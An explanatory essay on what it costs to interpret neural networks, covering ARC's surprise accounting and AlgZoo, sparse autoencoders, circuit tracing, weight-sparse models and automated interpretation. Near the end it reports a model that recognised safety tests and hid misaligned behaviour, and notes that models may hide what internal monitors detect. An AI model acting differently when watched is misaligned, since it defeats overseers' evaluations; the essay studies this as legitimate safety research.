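Specifying that the final gate is an OR takes one bit, because the gate could as easily have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three quarters of the time, so each of the 256 outputs now carries only $\log_2(4/3)$, or 0.415, bits of surprise. The total falls to about 107.25 bits.

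The circuit also has two halves that read the same inputs. Comparing their NOT gates reveals a regular pattern, which takes 15 more bits to state. On its own, this pattern makes the outputs only slightly less surprising, and the total hardly changes, at 107.17 bits. A second pattern, that every AND in one half has an OR in the same place in the other, takes seven more bits to state and completes the explanation. Together, the two patterns show that one half is the exact negation of the other. Since "A or not A" is always true, no surprise is left, and the total falls to 1 + 15 + 7 = 23 bits. A partial explanation can therefore seem almost worthless even when it needs only one more observation.

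Choosing all the gates at random would produce these 23 coincidences together about once in $2^{23}$, or 8 million, attempts. The surprise of the explanation therefore matches the amount of selection needed to produce the behaviour, so there is no reason to look for a better one.

Unlike the 23-bit explanation, the one-bit explanation is not a proof, because an OR gate can output "false". It still earns credit under surprise accounting. Under this method, researchers can also treat something as random if nobody knows of a pattern in it, as with the output of a cryptographic function. Interpretability researchers already reason this way. When they explain how one curve-detecting neuron activates another, they assume that no third neuron cancels the effect unless they have found one, whereas a proof would have to rule it out.

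Surprise accounting relies more on judgement than a proof does. Someone has to decide which observations count as coincidences and how likely each was. Nobody can measure exactly how many bits of selection a network received from training, and the number of bits in its weights is only an upper limit on that amount.

### Finding the second-largest number

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center released AlgZoo, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, as test cases for anyone who wants to understand networks fully. ARC has spent by far the most time on recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. With $d$ neurons and a list of $n$ numbers, such a network updates its neurons by

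$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t),$$

starting from zero. After the last number it gives each position the score $W^{oh}h_n$. This takes $d + d^2 + nd$ parameters. The inputs are independent draws from the standard normal distribution.

| Neurons | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's handmade version | Does ARC fully understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
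| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 neurons | No |

With only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. In ARC's handmade version, the neurons hold $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_0)$ after the first number, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)$ after the second. The first position's score is the first neuron minus the second, which is $x_1 - x_0$, and the second position's score is its negative. On the inputs 3 and 5, the scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly outputs the first position.

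The trained network does nearly the same. Its ReLUs divide the plane of possible inputs into six wedges. In each, the second position's score minus the first's is $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, with positive coefficients. ARC checked from the weights that the sign is always right in four of the wedges. In the other two, $a_0$ and $a_1$ differ by about one part in $2^{11}$, so the network errs only when the two numbers are almost equal. These errors fill a sliver of the plane with an expected share of

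$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000},$$

which is very close to the measured error rate. The estimate takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

ARC's surprise count for this explanation is 40 bits. Checking the signs of the ten parameters and the sizes of four of them adds 14 bits. Checking which coefficient is larger in four wedges adds 4 bits, and the two near-equalities add 11 bits each. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the selection that training applied, because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal.

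Going through the wedges one by one is too crude for the network with 32 parameters. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of cases, and its method was roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC is less sure that this amounts to full understanding.

### The network with 432 parameters

In the network with 16 neurons, the Alignment Research Center worked out what five of them do. Two keep track of the largest number so far (or zero, if every number is negative). Call their values $p$ and $q$. When a new number $x$ arrives, they change to approximately

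$$p' = p + q, \qquad q' = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - p - q).$$

The sum $p + q$ is always the maximum so far. On the inputs 3, 9 and 5, the pair $(p, q)$ goes from (0, 3) to (3, 6) to (9, 0), and the sums are 3, 9 and 9.

The other three neurons build on these two. One holds the maximum so far minus the newest number. The other two hold the same quantity, but one leaves the second-newest number out of the maximum and the other leaves out the third-newest. Leaving a number out changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the maximum drops to the second-largest. This helps with the task, and ARC's handmade network uses ten such features, one for each position.

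Most of the remaining 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to neurons in the handmade network. Each description is also approximate, and the errors matter more for neurons further along the chain. As a result, ARC has no good estimate of the network's accuracy from its weights.

Sampling is hard to beat here because it takes so little compute. One run of this network takes 2,880 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. Those runs are enough to estimate the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would regard a mechanistic estimate that matched this performance as a major research breakthrough, and full understanding as harder still. It has published the problem as an open challenge. Since an estimate for one network could be close by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging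 the squared error over many noisy copies.

### What readers found

Two readers made progress on this network in the comments under the Alignment Research Center's post. One described the signals that four of its neurons receive from the previous step as an almost linear function of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. This description accounted for about 99% of the variance in the signals. The reader could only partly explain how the weights produce this behaviour, and did not know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

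The other reader, Martin Keane, looked at the whole network. He found that removing almost any neuron badly hurts the network's accuracy. He sorted most of the neurons into comparators, "wave" neurons and "bridge" neurons. In his account, the network's state moves along a spiral as the network processes the list, and the state's angle encodes a position. A smaller signal encodes whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

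A commenter asked whether Keane could use this to estimate the network's accuracy, which would mean deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them, and added that he seemed to be getting close. Keane then observed that which ReLUs are on is fairly predictable once the largest and second-largest numbers have appeared. The remaining steps therefore combine into a single linear calculation, which differs for each of the 90 possible pairs of positions. He was not sure that this was what ARC wanted, and he did not give an accuracy estimate.

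His analysis also leaves out the eight smaller numbers in each list, which make the task difficult for this network. Keane reported that the network is right every time if all the numbers except the two largest are set to zero. An explanation of that simpler case can't account for the 4.7% of ordinary lists that the network gets wrong, because those errors depend on the other eight numbers.

Keane got this far within about two weeks of the post. Neither reader said in the comments whether an AI system had helped. Nobody appears to have published a full solution since. ARC has turned to random networks, where its estimates do beat sampling, and has started a public contest to improve those estimates.

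### How fast does the cost grow?

Two successes and one failure are too few to show how fast the work grows with network size, especially since nobody has published how many hours any of the attempts took. A language model with 4.32 billion parameters is ten million times larger than the network that ARC failed to fully understand. The AlgZoo results are compatible with both linear growth, which would make the work for such a model enormous but perhaps possible to automate, and exponential growth, which would make it infeasible.

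The number of parameters may also be the wrong measure of size. The networks that find the largest of four numbers have 19 times as many parameters as the one ARC could not fully explain, yet their main mechanism was much easier to find. They apply attention once, while that recurrent network applies its ReLUs ten times in succession. Across all steps, ARC's three networks apply 4, 12 and 160 ReLUs, which allows $2^4$, $2^{12}$ and $2^{160}$ patterns of on and off. Most of the $2^{160}$ patterns can never occur, but ARC considers a case-by-case analysis of the largest network impractical. The number of cases grows exponentially with the number of steps, which limits that method but not necessarily others.

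A network can also be hard to understand because it is small. ARC's handmade solution for lists of ten needs 22 neurons, but the trained network has only 16. It probably has too few neurons for such a tidy arrangement and has to spread the computation across them, which would fit Keane's finding that it depends on nearly all of them. A larger network trained on the same task might be easier to interpret.

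Standards for full understanding also differ. Gross and colleagues described how their networks find the largest number in a list, but did not explain why the networks fail on 0.08% of lists. ARC would probably not count that as full understanding. Conversely, Keane's account of the spiral might satisfy a researcher who only wanted to know roughly how the network works. Some of the difficulty may also come from a lack of effort, since ARC thinks the field has spent too little time trying to fully understand slightly complex models.

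Christiano's hope in *Returning to ARC*, that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it, currently looks doubtful for the network with 432 parameters. An ordinary computer can train such a network quickly, but several researchers have not fully explained it despite substantial effort. However, they worked largely by hand, and Christiano's hope depends on an automatic search that ARC has not yet designed.

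## What does interpreting a large language model cost, and can it cost less?

The people who tried to explain a network with 432 parameters could examine every neuron. A large language model has billions of parameters, so researchers usually build and study a simplified description of it instead. Most published costs are for building and reading these descriptions.

### The price of a dictionary

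The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder. Let $x$ be the list of $n$ activations at one place in a model. The autoencoder computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $f$ has $M$ entries, far more than $n$, and $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so $\hat x$ rebuilds the activations from the few features that are active. Training minimises

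$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda\,\|f\|_0,$$

where $\|f\|_0$ is the number of active features. A larger $\lambda$ gives shorter descriptions with larger errors.

The two grids of weights contain $2nM$ numbers. With 5,000 activations and a million features, that is 10 billion numbers for one place in one layer.

Gemma Scope 2 is a public collection of such tools for Google's Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes autoencoders for three places in every layer. Each autoencoder's dictionary has between 16,000 and a million features, of which 10 to 150 are meant to be active at a time. According to Google DeepMind (2025), producing the collection involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. The five Gemma 3 models have about 44 billion parameters between them,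 so the tools have over 20 times as many parameters as the models. Much of that total is duplication, because the collection includes several dictionaries of different sizes for the same place, and separate versions for the chat models.

Google DeepMind (2024) also reported that producing the first Gemma Scope took about 15% as much computation as training the language model Gemma 2 9B. The stored activations took up about a fifth as much space as the data for the second collection. A partial description of a model can therefore take much less computation than training the model.

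Describing several layers together takes more resources than describing them separately. A transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder, imitates the computation of a multilayer perceptron inside the model. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Counting each pairing of a layer read from with a layer contributed to, a model with 18 layers has 171 pairs and a model with 36 has 666. McDougall and colleagues used specialised code to make the computation grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers, but the number of parameters still grows with the square of the number of layers. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest of the five model sizes, but they trained crosscoders that cover four layers each for all five.

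Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a model's multilayer perceptrons form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders produce, and they trace circuits directly through these neurons. If this works generally, researchers could skip training a dictionary for that part of the model, though they would still have to interpret the neurons.

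### What the dictionary leaves out

Researchers measure a dictionary's errors mainly by the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction fails to capture, and by how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations. McDougall and colleagues found that larger dictionaries give better reconstructions, and that their features are about as easy to interpret as those of smaller ones. But smaller dictionaries completely miss some features that larger ones contain, and measuring how much any dictionary misses remains an open problem.

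The loss can be substantial even with a very large dictionary. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4. When the autoencoder's reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth as much computation.

A small unexplained share of the variance can also include something important. Suppose the activations have an average squared size of 1, and one feature adds 100 to the squared size on one token in a million. That feature accounts for about 0.01% of the total, so a dictionary could capture 99.99% of the total and still miss the feature. If the feature controls a rare but dangerous behaviour, the missing 0.01% matters more than most of the rest.

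### Reading one traced computation

A dictionary lists features but doesn't show how the model uses them. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a way to follow them through a language model with 18 layers. The method replaces the model's multilayer perceptrons with a cross-layer transcoder. For a single prompt, it draws an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. With the attention pattern held fixed, these contributions add up, and each one is the feature's activation times the strength of its connection. For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of strength 0.3 contributes 0.6.

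Because attention is held fixed, the graph doesn't explain why the model used information from one word and not another. When Anthropic (2025) released its tools to the public, it said that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output. Its researchers reported that a person needed a few hours to understand a graph, even for a prompt of tens of words. They got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes.

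At three hours per graph, 1,000 prompts would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work, and would yield about 250 satisfying explanations, each covering only one prompt. Researchers need a new graph for each prompt because the connections between features are much noisier when described for all prompts at once.

A clear graph can also be wrong about the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests these transcoders on a toy model whose logic is known. Suppose the model computes B from A and then C from B. A transcoder that can write to every later layer may learn to predict C directly from A. Its output is still right, but the graph shows B and C each computed separately from A. Someone who relied on the graph would wrongly expect that changing B has no effect on C.

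### Why these figures don't give a total

It is tempting to estimate the price of full understanding by extending the error curve until it reaches zero. Suppose, for illustration, that dictionaries with 16,000, 256,000 and 4 million features leave 30%, 20% and 15% of the variance unexplained. Each is 16 times as large as the one before. If we number the sizes $k = 1, 2, 3$, two formulas fit these figures perfectly:

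$$E_1(k) = 10\% + 20\% \times 2^{-(k-1)}, \qquad E_2(k) = \frac{60\%}{k+1}.$$

For the next size, 64 million features, the two formulas predict 12.5% and 12%, which would be hard to tell apart. But the first formula never falls below 10%, while the second falls towards zero. Even under the second, reaching 1% would take a dictionary about $10^{70}$ times as large as the first dictionary. Real measurements may follow neither curve, but a steadily improving score doesn't show that completeness is achievable in practice.

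Researchers also don't know what score would be enough. McDougall and colleagues report that the field has no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality. Even an error of zero would only mean that the dictionary had copied the activations exactly. Someone would still have to explain what each feature represents, how the model computes it and what the model does with it. Estimating the time and information that full understanding needs would require a standard that covers all of this, such as surprise accounting, and nobody has applied one to a large language model.

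### Training networks that are easier to read

Researchers can train a network whose weights are easier to follow instead of describing an ordinary one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on computer code while forcing most weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix, gradually reducing how many they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

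They chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that performed well when they froze every other component at its average value. For the same task performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicts code equally well. Performance dropped severely when they removed the circuit and kept everything else, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

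The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another's output is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text. The model then produces the matching closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Two open brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but in 100 tokens they give 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and that a stray open bracket in an earlier comment would make it add one too many. Both predictions were correct. This is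 better evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone, because the researchers used the mechanism to find failures they had not already seen.

These explanations took about one researcher-day each, for three tasks that looked especially simple. They also leave out most of what the components do. The quotation-mark task uses nine of the 41 connections between its circuit's components and the rest of the model, and the bracket task uses four of 283. Gao and colleagues think the bracket circuit would be hard to trace without already having a task in mind, and understanding the whole model would require tracing circuits without one.

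Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense ones, to train and to run. If a dense model takes ten days to train, an equally capable sparse one would take 2.7 to 27 years on the same hardware. Better software could reduce this gap, but Gao and colleagues consider it unlikely that sparse models will ever reach the frontier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that it is still difficult to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

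Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes it both more capable and easier to interpret. One reason is that the positions of the nonzero weights also carry information. Recording which million of a billion possible weights are nonzero takes about 11.4 million bits, on top of the 16 million bits for their values at 16 bits each. The model can therefore store more without giving each neuron more connections.

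Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside small modules called bridges, which convert its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to produce a single mark where it should have produced a double one. A second experiment had a weaker effect. The results suggest that the two models share some mechanisms, but the experiments cover only two simple behaviours in a four-layer model.

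They see two ways to go further. One is to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, in the hope that larger models contain the same mechanisms. The other is to explain a frontier model only on a narrow set of important inputs, such as those involving deception. Both would reduce the work by explaining less of the frontier model.

### Small circuits that mislead

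A replication from February 2026, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirms that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but finds that the search can produce circuits that misrepresent the model. In one test, the target was a circuit that would predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, in the place where a pronoun belonged. There was no reason for the model to have learned this nonsense rule, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 components that followed it more than 95% of the time. A circuit for choosing the right pronoun needed about ten components.

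Another test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. If the two people always have different genders, a circuit can get the pronoun right by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model gave the right pronoun about 81% of the time even when both people had the same gender, so it couldn't have been relying on the second rule. But when the search ran 100 times from different starting points on mixed-gender pairs, many of the circuits that passed used only the second rule and failed on same-gender pairs.

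These experiments set the removed components to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used average values. The replication found that average values usually gave larger circuits, with about 100 components for a task as simple as matching a pronoun, and suggests that these circuits might have been more faithful. It criticizes the search rather than sparse training. Nobody has checked whether a faithful search would still find smaller circuits in sparse models. It might, but perhaps not circuits 16 times smaller.

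### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition looks for simple parts in the weights of an existing network, so nobody has to train a sparse one. It writes the weights as a sum of components and tries to make each input depend on only a few of them. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

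On the input (1, 1), the second component gives zero, so the first produces the whole output. On (1, −1), the second produces the whole output. If the network receives only multiples of these two inputs, the sum separates two mechanisms, even though every entry of the original grid contributes to both.

Decomposing a network's weights into components that add up to them describes the network's computation, while a dictionary of activations describes only the intermediate results. But many different sets of components add up to the same weights, so a decomposition may reflect the training procedure that found it more than the network's own mechanisms.

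Checking that a component is unnecessary for some input is also difficult. In a comment on the replication, a researcher who works on the method said that in a large network, one can often get any desired result by removing components whose effects cancel. The researcher's team therefore stopped removing all the supposedly unnecessary components at once. They first removed random selections of them, and later let an adversary choose the selection that did the most damage. An explanation that passes is more trustworthy, but the adversary needs limits, because otherwise it can exploit random noise to break even a faithful explanation.

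The extra tests take more computation, and nobody has published a full decomposition of a frontier model that would show how much computation one takes. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) is a recent attempt to extract circuits with less computation by decomposing a model's weights.

### Letting AI systems do the interpreting

Human time is the easiest resource to save, because language models can write explanations much faster than people can. The problem is checking them without having a person read each one. McDougall and colleagues show a language model some texts in which a feature is active and some in which it isn't, and ask it to describe the feature. The language model must then use this description to sort a mixed set of texts by whether the feature is active. A high score shows that the description predicts when the feature is active, but doesn't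 show how the feature affects the output of the model being interpreted.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) use a test that does involve the output. They remove a single weight from a model and record the passages where its predictions change most. A language model then reads these passages and writes 100 short programs, each meant to identify the positions in a text where the weight matters. For example, one program might select every token that follows a quotation mark.

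To score a program $f$, they remove the weight everywhere except where $f$ says it matters. Let $\mathrm{CE}_0$ be the original model's average error in predicting text, $\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing$ the error with the weight removed everywhere, and $\mathrm{CE}_f$ the error with the weight kept only where $f$ applies. The recovery is

$$R(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_f - \mathrm{CE}_0}{\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing - \mathrm{CE}_0}.$$

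They also calculate the recovery for "not $f$", which keeps the weight only where $f$ does not apply. The score is the smaller of $R(f)$ and $1 - R(\text{not } f)$. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the error by 0.010, keeping it only where $f$ applies leaves an increase of 0.002, and keeping it only where $f$ does not apply leaves an increase of 0.009. Then $R(f)$ is 0.8 and $R(\text{not } f)$ is 0.1, so the score is the smaller of 0.8 and 0.9, which is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best program scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all positions.

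| Model | Passed on the text used to write the program | Passed on new text | Passed reliably across ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are for nonzero weights in the models' multilayer perceptrons. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of these weights still have no short explanation that works reliably. The last column shows how much an automated result depends on the test used. The share of weights in Pythia-70m that have an explanation falls from 12% under the weakest test to almost none under the strictest.

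At 100 candidate programs per weight, a sparse model with 50,000 nonzero weights would need five million programs, each tested in two versions. A dense model with a billion weights would need 100 billion. Even if every weight passed, the results would show only when each weight matters, not how the weights work together.

A model's own account of its reasoning would take much less work to obtain, but *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) warns that such accounts, including the chain of thought, are unreliable and need checking against the model's internal mechanisms. AI interpreters can therefore reduce the time needed to propose explanations far more easily than the computation needed to test them. Gao and colleagues suspect that the main bottleneck is a lack of good units to describe. If so, faster interpreters will help only once someone has found those units.

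### Is full understanding worth the price?

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress by results on concrete test tasks. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and reduced their reconstruction error, but couldn't say what a lower, non-zero error meant. It learned more from practical tests, such as whether classifiers built from a few readable features work better on unfamiliar data. The team had expected that they would, but they mostly didn't. Sparse autoencoders remained useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

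The team's best example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction representing this awareness, then subtracted it from the model's activations. Misaligned behaviour then appeared at a rate of about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. The researchers discovered that the test results were misleading without fully understanding the model.

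Subtracting the direction removed only part of the problem. With only a partial account of how the model recognises tests, it is hard to know how much misaligned behaviour remained hidden, so the 8% shows that the first result was wrong but doesn't establish the true rate.

Leo Gao, whose team at OpenAI trained the weight-sparse models, defended the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking for himself and not for the company. He compared partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives little information and can mislead. Full understanding would be like using a proper debugger. It would also show why a safety method works, and so whether it is likely to keep working in very different future models. One commenter added that training a model against a signal from its internals encourages it to hide what the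 signal detects, and that a deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause instead.

As evidence of progress, Gao compares his team's work with a circuit for indirect object identification that researchers found in 2022. That circuit contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, and didn't cover the multilayer perceptrons. His team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours the new method, as he partly concedes, because his team trained new models to be readable while the earlier researchers studied an existing one. He also reports that every current method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures anyone has devised. Gao takes this to mean that the field has plenty of room to measure improvement, but the scores are equally compatible with the goal being out of reach, and he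 accepts that full understanding may not be possible.

Another commenter thought full understanding was clearly unattainable for people, because AI systems absorb more detail about the world than any person can hold. Looking up only the details relevant to one question doesn't solve the problem, because the person would also have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer.

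ARC largely avoids this objection by giving the explanation to an algorithm. It hopes its method will need about as much computation as training the model. By comparison, Google DeepMind's first collection of dictionaries took less computation than training Gemma 2 9B, while training a sparse model takes far more than training an ordinary model of equal ability.

Nanda's team thinks that ambitious work should be judged by its results on tasks, not by reconstruction error. ARC's comparison with sampling is such a test, but nobody knows whether a mechanistic estimate could pass it for a trained language model.
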